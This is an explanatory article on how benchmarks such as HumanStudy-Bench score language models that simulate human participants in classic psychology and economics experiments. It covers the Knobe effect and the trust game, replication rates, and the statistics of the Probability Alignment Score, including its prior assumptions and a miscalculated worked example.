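# Scoring how well language models reproduce published scientific findings

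## Published findings and the ways a model can reproduce them

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a psychologist's questionnaire or play an economist's bargaining game in the role of a human participant. Since about 2022, researchers have rerun published experiments with a model in place of the participants to check whether its answers lead to the same conclusion as the human answers did. The standard is the published result, meaning the human result reported in the original paper. Several benchmarks now score models across many studies. One of the newest, *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), uses 12 classic experiments in psychology and economics.

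### Knobe's chairman

One of the twelve is Knobe (2003), *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*. Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story about a company. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will raise profits and will also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants the profit. The program goes ahead and the environment suffers. Of the people who read this version, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. The others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and 23% of them said that he helped the environment intentionally.

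The gap surprised people because the chairman's state of mind looks identical in the two stories. Philosophers had been arguing over whether people ever bring about side effects intentionally. Knobe concluded that the ordinary use of "intentionally" depends on whether the side effect is good or bad.

Knobe's hypothesis was that people call a harmful side effect intentional more often than a helpful one. The null hypothesis is that harm or help makes no difference. The percentages correspond to 32 of 39 people in the harm condition and 9 of 39 in the help condition who called the side effect intentional. Under the null hypothesis, we would expect about 20 of those 41 people in each group. The chi-squared statistic (χ²) measures how far the counts are from that expectation, and here it is 27.2. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the null hypothesis were true.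 For Knobe's data it is about 2 in 10 million, though the paper reports only p < .001. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below .05.

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. With 39 people per group and a true gap of 82% against 23%, power is above 99.9%. If the true gap were 60% against 40%, the same study would reach significance only about four times in ten. Power matters more than usual with models, because a researcher can run a model 10,000 times about as easily as 78. A gap of 55% against 45% is far from significant with 39 answers per group (p is about .38) but highly significant with 1,000 per group (p is below 1 in 100,000). Liu and colleagues therefore run the same number of simulated participants as the original study had human ones.

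Effect size measures how large a difference is, not how sure one can be that it exists. It is usually expressed as Cohen's d, the difference between group means in standard deviations, and a d of 0.8 counts as large. Results from yes-or-no answers must first be converted to d. Liu and colleagues convert the odds ratio, here (32/7) ÷ (9/30) ≈ 15.2, to d ≈ ln(15.2) × √3/π ≈ 1.50. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) gives 1.45 for the same data, so the choice of conversion makes a small difference. That project repeated 28 published effects on thousands of people each. For Knobe's story, it found a d of 1.75 among 7,982 participants, who rated intentionality on a seven-point scale.

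A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the effect exists than if it does not. Liu and colleagues approximate it for a table of counts as exp((χ² − ln n)/2). For Knobe's table, where χ² = 27.2 and n = 78, this gives about 91,000. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can favour the null hypothesis. If χ² had been 1, it would have been about 0.19, meaning the data would be about five times more probable without an effect than with one.

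To test whether a model reproduces Knobe's result, one can give it each version of the story many times with the original wording and question, treat each run as one simulated participant, and run the same chi-squared test on the answers. Suppose the answer is yes in 25 of 39 runs of the harm version and 14 of 39 runs of the help version. The difference is significant (p is about .01) and in the right direction, so the conclusion matches, but d is only about 0.64, less than half the human value. If the answer is yes in every harm run and no in every help run, the conclusion also matches, but the model has failed to reproduce the disagreement among the human participants. The designer of a score has to decide which of these mismatches to penalise.

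Human results also vary between studies. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the question to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and got 90.5% for harm and 7.5% for help, a d of about 2.6 by the odds-ratio conversion. A Persian-language study, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* (roughly, "Measuring the replicability of the Knobe effect"), gave 416 Iranian students sixteen scenarios and found the asymmetry in none of them. Its scenarios were new, so the result may be due to wording, culture or both. A model scored against 82% and 23% is being compared with 78 people in one New York park.

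### Four things to ask of a model

The chairman experiment allows at least four requests, and in casual talk all of them can pass for "the model reproduces the finding":

- Simulate the participants. The model reads the story as a participant would and answers the question, 78 times over.
- Predict the result. The model reads a description of the design and estimates what share of people will say yes in each condition.
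- State what the literature concludes. The model answers a question such as "What has research found about side effects and intentional action?"
- Recompute the result. The model receives the 78 answers as data and works out whether the difference is significant.

HumanStudy-Bench tests simulation. Its models produce individual answers, which ordinary statistical software then analyzes, so the models never have to report what a study concluded.

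A model that succeeds at one of these may fail at another. For example, a model that can recite Knobe's percentages may still answer no to both versions of the chairman story because the chairman was aiming only at profit. That is a respectable philosophical position (Knobe cites Alfred Mele as having held it), but 78 such answers would show no gap between the versions. Conversely, Liu and colleagues found that one model correctly identified the story's source in only 5% of runs but still reproduced the effect almost perfectly.

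There is a related hint in how models acquire the effect. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared two versions of three small open models, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The pretrained version has only learned to continue text. The finetuned version has had further training to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Across 80 scenarios of Knobe's type, the pretrained versions rated good and bad side effects as about equally intentional, while the finetuned versions all rated the bad ones higher. Pretraining is where a model would have read most of the papers on the Knobe effect, so having read about it was apparently not enough to produce it. (I would not lean on this too hard, if only because pretrained models are poor at answering direct questions, and noisy ratings would also look flat.)

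Recall is also a poor substitute for prediction. A model that answered "82% and 23%" for the German sample would be off by 8 percentage points in the harm condition and 15 in the help condition, and it would get the whole pattern wrong for the Iranian students.

Simulation differs from prediction because a forecast is one number per condition, whereas a simulation is 39 separate answers that should vary roughly as people's do. The standard can also differ, since results can be compared with the published finding or with a later replication. In one study that Klein and colleagues repeated, 27 people had copied out a story about an ethical or an unethical act, and those with the unethical story found cleaning products more desirable (d = 1.02, p = .01). Among 7,001 new participants, the effect was 0.00. Simulated participants who showed no effect would fail to reproduce the published result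 but would match the replication. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) uses simulated answers to 14 studies from the same project to try to flag findings that may not replicate.

Recomputing a finding doesn't require understanding how people think. If someone swapped the "harm" and "help" labels in Knobe's data, a correct recomputation would show the effect reversed, while a model working from memory would report the published effect. Recomputing can also reveal discrepancies in reported numbers that no simulation could. Knobe ran a second experiment with 42 people, using a story about a lieutenant and his soldiers, and reported that 77% of one group and 30% of the other said yes (χ² = 9.5). Liu and colleagues list 21 people in each group, but no whole number out of 21 comes to 77%. Groups of 22 and 20, with 17 and 6 people saying yes, fit all the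 numbers Knobe reported.

### From four experiments to one score

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) gave the field an early template, the Turing Experiment, in which a model stands in for a whole sample of participants in a particular study. The name comes from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for one person in front of a judge. A program combines participant details (in this paper, a title and surname such as Ms. Huang) with an experimental condition, has the model complete the text, and records each simulated session. The procedure should be zero-shot, meaning that neither the program nor the model's training data contains earlier results from that experiment, because the model might otherwise repeat them.

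Aher and colleagues acknowledge that this last condition is nearly impossible to meet with famous studies, so they also wrote new materials for three of their four experiments. The four were the Ultimatum Game (accept or refuse someone's split of $10), garden-path sentences (grammatical sentences that look ungrammatical at first), Stanley Milgram's obedience study, and general-knowledge questions that test the wisdom of crowds. In the first two, only the largest of five OpenAI models matched the human pattern. In the Milgram simulation, 75 of 100 simulated participants kept giving shocks to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 participants. With samples that small, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in four.

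On the general-knowledge questions, the newer models imitated a crowd of people less well because they were too accurate. Most of their simulated participants gave exactly correct answers to obscure questions, such as the melting point of aluminium. Aher and colleagues called this "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspected that it came from training models to be more truthful.

In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) moved from hand-picked classics to 14 studies from Many Labs 2, running GPT-3.5 about 1,000 times on each. They could not analyse six of the studies as planned because nearly every run gave the same answer. The model reproduced the original results of three of the other eight. Knobe's study was one of the six they could not analyse as planned. In it, 100% of runs gave the chairman the maximum blame for the harm,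 compared with 49% of humans. 99.2% of runs also gave him the maximum praise for the help, so the human asymmetry was missing. When Park and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, 96.3% of runs gave him no praise, while blame stayed near the maximum. The model therefore showed either no asymmetry or a far stronger one than people do, depending on the order of the options.

Later models did better on larger collections. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) covered 133 published findings about media effects and reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%), but only 6 of 22 interactions, where the influence of one factor depends on another. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites a replication by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects and 46% to 63% of interactions across dozens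 of psychology experiments. The effects GPT-4 produced were often larger than the human ones. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) had already found exaggerated effects in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, which ran eight studies on four models, and they traced part of the exaggeration to answers that varied too little.

The models improved as these percentages rose from 37.5% to about 80%, but the studies and the rules for counting a success also changed, so the rise does not measure the models' progress alone. A count of successes also treats p = .049 and p = .051 as opposite results, and it does not account for the strength of the original human evidence.

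Liu and colleagues designed HumanStudy-Bench to score very different experiments on one scale without that sharp cutoff. They score each agent, which is a base model plus instructions on whom to play and how. Their Probability Alignment Score (PAS) runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that the human data and the agent's data support the same hypothesis, starting from a Bayes factor for each. ("Alignment" here means agreement with published results, not a model's values or safety.) Averaging over studies gives one number per agent. Four models averaged 0.968 on Knobe's experiment and 0.352 on a trust game, in which one player sends money to another and hopes to get some of it back.

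## Turning published studies into tests

Scoring a model on Knobe's chairman story requires turning a journal article into a program that presents the story, collects the answers and runs the statistics. Liu and colleagues do this in four stages, which they call Filter, Extract, Execute and Evaluate. They began with about 100 candidate papers and kept 12.

The trust game, on which models scored so badly, is a good example to follow through the stages. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published it in 1995 in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*. They paired 120 undergraduates at the University of Minnesota. In each pair, a sender had $10 and chose how much to pass to a receiver in another room. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the receiver chose how much to give back. If the sender passes $5, for example, the receiver gets $15, and if the receiver returns $7, the sender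 ends up with $12. A purely selfish receiver would return nothing, and a sender who expected this would send nothing. After the first 32 pairs had played, another 28 pairs saw a report of what those 32 had done, which is the "social history" in the title.

### From paper to program

To get through the Filter stage, a study has to meet three criteria:

- The paper documents the experiment in full, including the materials, instructions and conditions. It need not describe the participants.
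- The outcomes are measurable, and the paper specifies its statistical tests and reports effect sizes.
- A model can take part. This rules out experiments that need special equipment, bodily measurements such as brain scans, or long training programmes.

A language model reads each candidate paper and fills in a checklist of possible reasons to exclude it. Human reviewers correct the checklist and decide whether to exclude the paper. The trust game is an easy case because its rules are short and each player only has to name a sum of money.

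In the Extract stage, a language model pulls the design, the statistical tests and the human results from the paper, along with any participant details it reports. For the trust game, the design includes the $10, the tripling, the two roles and the two conditions. In their second paper on the benchmark, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) report that reviewers check every extracted parameter against the original. Mistakes can probably still get through, since the first paper lists impossible group sizes for Knobe's second experiment.

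The language model also drafts the code for running each study in the Execute stage, and people review and test that code before using it. When the code runs, a simulated sender reads the rules and names an amount from $0 to $10. A simulated receiver learns how much has arrived and names an amount to return. In the social-history condition, both players also get the report on earlier pairs. The experiment's code is separate from the agent, so a researcher can swap in another model, or change the instructions about whom to play, without changing anything else. If an agent answers in free text, another model puts the answer into a fixed format and is told not to fill in anything missing.

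In the Evaluate stage, ordinary statistical code, not a language model, runs the study's tests on the simulated answers and compares the outcome with the published one. In the trust game, one test is whether the report changes how much senders pass on. Suppose simulated senders pass $5 on average without the report and $6 with it, with a standard deviation of $2.50. With 32 and 28 senders, the difference is not significant (t = 1.55, p = .13), although d is 0.4. Because the simulation keeps the original sample size, it also keeps the original study's low statistical power. If the true effect were d = 0.4, an experiment this small would detect it only about one time in three.

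Using the original analysis matters because a published conclusion depends on the analysis as well as on the answers. A different statistical test could create or hide a disagreement between model and humans even if their answers stayed the same. Some conclusions can also be drawn only from the whole group's answers. In one of the twelve studies, André Gagnon and Richard Bourhis (1996) divided 94 students into two groups by tossing a coin and had them share out points between the groups. Afterwards the researchers measured how strongly each student identified with their group, split the sample at the median, and found that the stronger identifiers favoured their own group more. Testing whether a model reproduces that result requires collecting answers from all 94 simulated participants and splitting them the same way.

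The benchmark repeats any flaw in the original analysis. For instance, a median split records only which half of the sample each student fell into and discards how strongly they identified.

### The twelve studies

Liu and colleagues sort their studies into individual cognition, strategic interaction and social psychology, with four in each.

| Domain | Experiment | What participants did | Result to reproduce |
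|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | False consensus (1977) | Made a choice and estimated how many peers would do the same | People think their own choice is more common than those who chose otherwise do |
| Cognition | Anchoring (1995) | Said whether a quantity was above or below a given number, then estimated it | Estimates shift towards the number |
| Cognition | Framing (1981) | Chose between a sure and a risky option, described as gains or as losses | Gains favour the sure option, losses the risky one |
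| Cognition | Representativeness (1972) | Judged how likely various samples were | People go by how typical a sample looks and neglect its size |
| Strategy | Beauty contest (1995) | Guessed a number from 0 to 100, aiming for a set multiple of the average guess | First guesses reflect only a few steps of reasoning, and later ones move towards the equilibrium |
| Strategy | Prisoner's dilemma (1992) | Chose to cooperate or compete in one-off games | More cooperation when the other player's move is unknown |
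| Strategy | Bargaining (1994) | Proposed how to split $5 or $10 | Higher offers when the other person can refuse |
| Strategy | Trust game (1995) | Sent and returned money | Effects of the report on the amounts sent and returned |
| Social | Side effects (2003) | Judged Knobe's stories | Harm seems more intentional than help |
| Social | Impressions (1946) | Formed an impression of someone from a list of traits | Swapping "warm" for "cold", or reordering the list, changes the impression |
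| Social | Minimal groups (1996) | Shared out points between two arbitrary groups | Stronger identifiers favour their own group more |
| Social | Campus drinking (1993) | Rated their own and other students' comfort with drinking | Students think others are more comfortable than they are themselves |

Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky or both co-wrote four of the twelve studies. The first HumanStudy-Bench paper gives the studies' dates as 1946 to 2007, but the newest study on its list is Knobe's, from 2003, and the second paper gives 2003 as the end date. Each agent supplies 6,588 simulated participants across the suite.

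### What the reconstructions leave out

Money is the most obvious loss, since nobody pays a simulated participant. This affects one of the treatments in the bargaining study, in which Robert Forsythe and three colleagues (1994) had 230 University of Iowa students divide money under two sets of rules. In an ultimatum game, the other person can refuse the offer, leaving both with nothing, while in a dictator game they have to accept it. Some students played for real money and others for imaginary money, and dictators were more generous when the money was imaginary. A model gets only a description of the money in either condition. It may still reproduce the difference, but only by answering as people would if told the money was real.

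The same result is a reason for caution about the trust game. If people give away more when nothing is at stake, a model's failure to match paid students could be partly due to the missing payment.

Physical and social settings disappear as well. In the reconstruction of Gagnon and Bourhis's experiment, the coin toss happens in text, with no visual materials, and simulated participants never sit in a room with other students. Liu and colleagues also leave out some experiments entirely. They reconstruct four experiments from Solomon Asch's 1946 paper on impressions, which account for 369 of its 811 students, and they omit a longitudinal study from the paper on campus drinking.

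The benchmark also uses the papers' published summaries rather than the original participants' individual answers. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, people learned that 72 families had had six children in a certain order of boys and girls, and estimated how many families had had them in another order. The two orders are about equally likely, so the right answer is about 72, but most people guessed lower because the second order looked less random. The evaluation code calculates the share of simulated participants who guess below 72 and compares it with the published share. Without the individual human answers, it cannot check whether the guesses vary as people's did, so a model that always guessed 71 would score the same as one that always guessed 10.

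### Which results deserve to be a standard

A published result can serve as a standard if disagreeing with it counts against the model. This requires that the reconstruction pose essentially the same problem as the original experiment, that the effect be real in the population the model is standing in for, and that the human evidence be strong enough to tell an effect from no effect. The three inclusion criteria mostly help with the first condition, since a study can be well documented, easy to quantify and easy to simulate but still be wrong.

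In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The replication teams either collected new data or used existing data that the original studies had not used. Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) were significant in the original direction. The figure is 49.3% when papers are weighted equally. About 40% of papers showed no significant effect on replication, and about 10% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

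The median effect also shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, which corresponds to a fall in Cohen's d from about 0.52 to 0.20. Psychology (49.0%) and economics (42.5%), which supply most of the material for these benchmarks, did about as badly as the other fields. Education did best, at 63.1%, but had only 13 papers.

These numbers depend on the definition of a successful replication. *Evaluation of replication success*, a statistical analysis of data from the same research programme, points out that researchers have not agreed on one. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 criteria and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original data with the new data, which meant the original result counted towards its own confirmation.

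Some of the half of the original claims that failed to replicate may still be true. Tyner and colleagues note that a replication can miss a real effect by chance, or because of an important difference in the sample or method that nobody recognised. Their replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects of the original size, but many true effects are probably smaller. A study with 545 participants, the median for the replications, would detect a correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. Some results are unclear. One of the original papers found that chief executives earn more in industries that are hard for new firms to enter. Jesper Wulff, the economist who re-examined that finding, says in Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* that the new evidence did not allow a confident conclusion either way.

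Even so, a success rate near 50% would undermine a benchmark that drew its findings at random from this literature. A perfect simulation of human participants, run on the 274 claims, would reach the published conclusion about as often as the new human studies supported it, or 55% of the time. A much cruder model that always produced a significant effect in the direction the researchers had predicted would reach it every time. The benchmark would rank the crude model far above the perfect one, because it would count any disagreement with a published result as an error, even when the result does not replicate and the model may be right.

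Tyner and colleagues point out that a finding can replicate and still be misinterpreted, because the original study and its replication may share a confound or a faulty measure. A reconstruction that copies the original materials would copy the flaw too.

### The price of choosing classics

Liu and colleagues avoid most of this problem by choosing famous experiments that other researchers have repeated. In the first paper, Liu and colleagues list 36 supporting replications, three for each study. In the second, they score only 45 of the individual hypotheses, excluding any for which the later evidence is mixed, contrary or missing. For 21 of the 45, a later experiment or meta-analysis tested the same contrast, or a very similar one, and found a result in the same direction. For the other 24, later research supports the broader effect but did not test that particular contrast.

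The trust game contributes four hypotheses, two with each kind of support. The prisoner's dilemma paper contributes one, supported by two studies of how much people value information they cannot use. That evidence fits a side experiment in which participants could pay to learn the other player's move. The paper's best-known result, that people cooperate more when they don't know the other player's move, apparently no longer counts towards the score.

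Even well-replicated effects are often smaller than the original study suggested. The second paper lists effect sizes (d or a close equivalent for percentages) for three of the classics alongside three follow-ups each:

| Effect | Original | Follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 1.05 | 0.31, 0.52, 0.97 |
| Higher offers in ultimatum than dictator games | 1.58 | 0.40, 0.39, 1.12 |
| Overestimating others' comfort with drinking | 1.31 | 0.44, 1.04, 0.70 |

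The follow-ups differ in method, so these comparisons are rough, but all nine results are below the original. HumanStudy-Bench compares a model's effect sizes with the original numbers, so a model that showed a framing effect of 0.4, between the 0.31 and 0.52 found in the two meta-analyses, would appear to badly underestimate the effect. The classic studies are therefore a more reliable standard for the direction of an effect than for its size.

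Choosing confirmed effects also leaves few null results, which are already scarce in published papers. Tyner and colleagues looked at all the claims in 200 papers and estimated that 2,747 of 3,066 (89.6%) were significant. Gagnon and Bourhis did report a null result, finding that students whose own outcomes depended on other group members favoured their group no more than students whose outcomes did not. But a screen for later results "in the same direction" suits such a finding poorly, because a null result has no direction. With so few nulls, a benchmark can hardly penalise a model for producing effects that people do not show.

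The suite's participants also come from a narrow range of times and places. Nearly all were students at Western universities, and the only non-students were Knobe's park visitors. The follow-up studies sampled more widely, and one on framing covered 19 countries, but the scores are still based on the original samples. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model can stand in for American undergraduates of the twentieth century than that it can stand in for Brazilian pensioners today.

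Finally, models are more likely to have been trained on descriptions of these experiments than of almost any others. This is hard to avoid if a benchmark requires replication, because it takes years to establish that an effect is robust, and in that time the study gets into reviews, textbooks and training data. A benchmark of experiments from last month would avoid this problem, but if those experiments are no more reliable than the ones from 2009 to 2018, about half of the findings it treats as correct would fail to replicate.

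*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SP-ABCBench, a set of 30 tests from 15 studies of how people think and act when their data or devices are at risk. One test is based on the finding that people disclosed more sensitive information when they had explicit control over which of their answers would be published. Li and colleagues require each study to report a measurable finding about a population, to use an experiment that works as text or images, and to be "widely cited or replicated". A study can therefore qualify through citations alone, even if no one has repeated it. Two questionnaires about security attitudes and habits account for 15 of the 30 tests.

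| Collection | Material | How the researchers chose it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanStudy-Bench | 12 classics | Well documented, feasible and supported by later research | Few nulls, and models have probably read about all of them |
| SP-ABCBench | 15 security and privacy studies | Measurable, feasible, and widely cited or replicated | Citation can stand in for replication |
| Park and colleagues' set | 14 studies from Many Labs 2 | Part of a project that had repeated each effect on thousands of people | Small, and the project's results are public |
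| Aher and colleagues' set | 4 experiments | Chosen by hand, with new materials for three | Too few to generalise from |

Many Labs 2 may be the best of these sources, because its replications were large and it published its failures along with its successes. The failures could supply the missing nulls. For example, the replication of the study of cleaning products found no effect in 7,001 people, which is stronger evidence than the original result from 27. To use such nulls, a benchmark has to score models against the replication. If it used the original result, it would reward a model for predicting an effect that the replication didn't find. Park and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with both sets of results, and either way it matched three of the eight studies they could analyse.

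## Scoring agreement on whether an effect exists

The simplest way to score a single test is to compare statistical significance in the human data and the model's data. The model passes if both p-values fall below .05 or neither does, and fails otherwise.

Liu and colleagues reject this rule for two reasons. One is that its sharp threshold treats p = .049 and p = .051 as opposite results. For example, if 24 of 39 simulated participants say that Knobe's chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 15 of another 39 say that he helped it intentionally, the p-value is .042 and the agent passes. If one more participant in the harm group had said no, the p-value would have been .070 and the agent would have failed.

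The other reason is that the human result depends partly on luck. As we saw, an experiment the size of the trust game has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.4. If that were the true effect in people, and a model simulated people perfectly, the human experiment and the simulation would agree on whether an effect exists only about 5 times in 9, which is little better than a coin toss.

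### From a test statistic to a score

PAS replaces the two verdicts with two probabilities. Let θ_h be 1 if the effect exists in the human population and 0 if it doesn't, and let θ_a be the same for the agent, meaning for the answers it would give over an unlimited number of runs. Someone who knew both values could score the test perfectly, with 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Nobody knows either value, so PAS estimates the probability that they match. For one test, this takes three steps:

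1. Turn each test statistic into a Bayes factor, Λ.
2. Turn each Bayes factor into a probability that the effect exists, π = Λ/(1 + Λ). A Bayes factor of 1 gives 0.5, and a Bayes factor of 9 gives 0.9. The formula assumes that an effect and no effect were equally likely before anyone saw the data.
3. Combine the human and agent probabilities into A = π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a). The first term is the probability that both populations have the effect, and the second is the probability that neither does.

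For Knobe's human data, Λ is about 91,000, so π_h is 0.99999. An agent that says yes in 25 of 39 harm runs and 14 of 39 help runs has a χ² of 6.2 and a Λ of 2.5, so π_a is 0.72, and A is also 0.72. When the human evidence for an effect is this strong, the second term is close to zero and the score is almost equal to π_a.

The threshold problem largely goes away. On Knobe's story, an agent with p = .049 would score 0.44 and one with p = .051 would score 0.43. The agent whose result depended on one participant would score either 0.47 or 0.37 instead of passing or failing.

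These scores may seem low for results on the border of significance. With 78 participants, p = .049 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 0.79, which slightly favours no effect. PAS is therefore stricter than the usual threshold, as well as smoother.

The same strictness applies to the human evidence. Suppose the published result had been p = .049 with 78 participants, so that π_h was 0.44. An agent that reproduced the published conclusion with an overwhelming effect would then score 0.44, slightly worse than the score of about 0.55 for an agent that showed no difference between conditions. Weak human evidence pulls every score towards 0.5. Liu and colleagues count this as an advantage because it avoids penalising an agent for failing to reproduce noise, but it also means that such a test provides almost no information about the agent.

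Another problem is that matching null results can score lower than matching strong effects. If humans and agent both show exactly no difference in a two-by-two table with 100 participants each, both Bayes factors are 0.1 and A is only 0.83, whereas two strong effects can score almost 1. The Bayes factor grows exponentially with χ², but χ² can't go below zero, and at zero the Bayes factor is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. A perfect match on a null result therefore can't score close to 1 unless the samples are very large.

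### Choosing a prior for the effect size

"No effect" is a precise hypothesis, but "some effect" is not. To calculate a Bayes factor, one has to say how probable effects of different sizes would be if there were an effect. Liu and colleagues use a different method for each kind of test:

| Test | Assumption or approximation |
|---|---|
| t-test | Effect sizes follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, centred on zero with a scale of 0.707 |
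| Analysis of variance | The same kind of distribution with a scale of 0.5 |
| Table of counts | Λ ≈ exp((χ² − df × ln n)/2), where df is the degrees of freedom, which is 1 for a two-by-two table |
| Binomial test (one proportion against a fixed value) | Every proportion from 0 to 1 is equally likely |

A scale of 0.707 means that half of the probability lies between d = −0.707 and d = 0.707. The binomial test is the easiest to work out by hand. If 15 of 20 simulated participants choose an option and the null hypothesis is 50%, the probability of exactly 15 is 1/21 when all proportions are equally likely and 0.0148 under the null. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two, 3.2, which gives π = 0.76. The p-value is .041, almost the same as the .042 in the chairman example, where π was only 0.47. Two tests with nearly equal p-values can therefore produce quite different scores, depending on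 the sample size and the kind of test.

A wider prior favours the null when the result is modest, because it puts more probability on large effects that the data rule out. In the trust-game illustration, where senders passed $5 without the report on earlier pairs and $6 with it, t was 1.55. The default scale gives a Bayes factor of about 0.71 and a π of 0.42. A scale of 0.5 raises π to 0.46, and a scale of 1.0 lowers it to 0.36.

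A shift of that size could matter for one test, but averaging mostly removes it. In their second paper, Liu and colleagues recalculated the scores of 40 agents with scales from 0.5 to 1.0. No agent's overall score moved by more than 0.007, and the ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.998 with the default. They also replaced the approximation for tables of counts with a more exact Bayes factor wherever they had the counts, which moved overall scores by at most 0.012.

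The starting odds of an effect matter more. When Liu and colleagues assumed that an effect was three times as likely as no effect, or a third as likely, overall scores moved by up to 0.059, but the rank correlation stayed above 0.95. Rankings therefore seem robust to these choices, although the second decimal place of a score means little.

### Effects that run backwards

The formula so far ignores direction. An agent that called the chairman's help intentional and his harm unintentional would show a strong effect, and PAS would count it as agreeing with people.

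Liu and colleagues fix this by splitting "an effect exists" into a positive effect (H₊) and a negative one (H₋), with H₀ for no effect. The score becomes the probability that humans and agent fall in the same one of the three states:

A = π_h₊ π_a₊ + π_h₋ π_a₋ + π_h₀ π_a₀

In the second paper, the probability of no effect is still 1/(1 + Λ). The remaining probability is split between the two directions according to how strongly the data support each one. For a two-by-two table, the split uses a normal approximation with z = √χ². For example, if χ² = 6.2, z is 2.5 and the observed direction gets 99.4% of the probability assigned to an effect.

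The table below applies both versions to five imaginary agents, each with 39 simulated participants per condition, and compares them with Knobe's human data.

| "Yes" for harm | "Yes" for help | Score ignoring direction | Three-way score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 14 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 14 | 25 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 39 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The three-way version works as intended in the last two rows but less well in the first. Knobe's participants said yes 32 times for harm and 9 times for help, so the agent in the first row is off by 7 and 9 answers, and the agent in the second row by 7 and 5. The first agent is less accurate but gets the perfect score, because PAS measures evidence that an effect exists, and exaggerating an effect strengthens that evidence.

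The benchmark divides the probability between the two directions instead of giving all of it to the observed one. Otherwise, a single answer could flip the sign of an estimate close to zero and make the score jump, which would bring back the kind of threshold PAS was meant to remove. In practice, treating the observed sign as certain changed overall scores by at most 0.020.

Some hypotheses have no direction. For example, a test of whether three groups differ can be significant because any one of them differs from the others. The benchmark scores these tests with the two-state formula, so an agent can score well even if it puts the groups in the wrong order.

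### A worked example that doesn't add up

The first HumanStudy-Bench paper illustrates PAS with the false-consensus study. The human evidence is so strong that π_h is practically 1. The agent's π_a is 0.13, from a Bayes factor of about 0.15. The formula therefore gives 1 × 0.13 + 0 × 0.87 = 0.13, but the paper prints 0.20.

Rounding can't explain the difference. A score of 0.20 with π_a = 0.13 would require π_h to be about 0.905, a Bayes factor of roughly 10. The short-story part of the study, with 320 students, found F(1, 312) = 49.1, and a rough calculation gives a Bayes factor in the hundreds of millions for that result. The three-way version can't explain the difference either. With human evidence this one-sided, it can only lower the score below 0.13, since some of the agent's 0.13 would go to the wrong direction.

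The most likely explanation is a mistake in the example. The benchmark calculates its scores with code, so a wrong number in the text doesn't necessarily affect them. But anyone checking their own implementation against the printed example would get a different answer even if their code was right.

### One truth or two

The score is a probability of agreement only under an assumption about how the human truth and the agent's truth are related. The appendix to the first paper makes two different assumptions about this.

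It begins with a single θ, shared by humans and agent, and assumes that the human data and the agent's data are independent once θ is fixed. The stated reason is that the agent wasn't trained on the individual responses in the study, so sampling error in the human data is unrelated to the randomness in the agent's answers. But if humans and agent share one θ, they agree by definition, so the probability of agreement is 1 whatever the data show and can't be used as a score.

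A page later, the derivation of PAS uses two truths, θ_h and θ_a, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of the other. These assumptions produce the formula, but they also make the prior probability that humans and the agent agree one half. Under them, learning that people show an effect would not change the probability that a model trained on human writing shows it too. The second paper drops the single truth and states that PAS depends on treating the two truths separately.

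To see how much this matters, let c be the probability of agreement before seeing any data, and keep an effect and no effect equally likely for each population. The probability of agreement after seeing the data is then

A = c(Λ_h Λ_a + 1) / [c(Λ_h Λ_a + 1) + (1 − c)(Λ_h + Λ_a)].

When c = 0.5, this is the same as the original two-state formula. When the human evidence is overwhelming, it simplifies to

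A = cΛ_a / (cΛ_a + 1 − c).

The agent from the false-consensus example has Λ_a = 0.15. Its score is 0.13 at c = 0.5 and 0.375 at c = 0.8, nearly three times as high with the same data. At c = 0.8, agreement starts out 4 times as likely as disagreement. The agent's data multiply those odds by 0.15, which gives odds of 0.6 to 1, or a probability of 0.375. At c = 0.9 the score would be 0.57, and at c = 1 we are back to a single truth and a score of 1.

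The score for a test with useless human data also changes. If Λ_h is 1, A equals c no matter what the agent does, so the neutral score of 0.5 comes from assuming that agreement is as likely as not.

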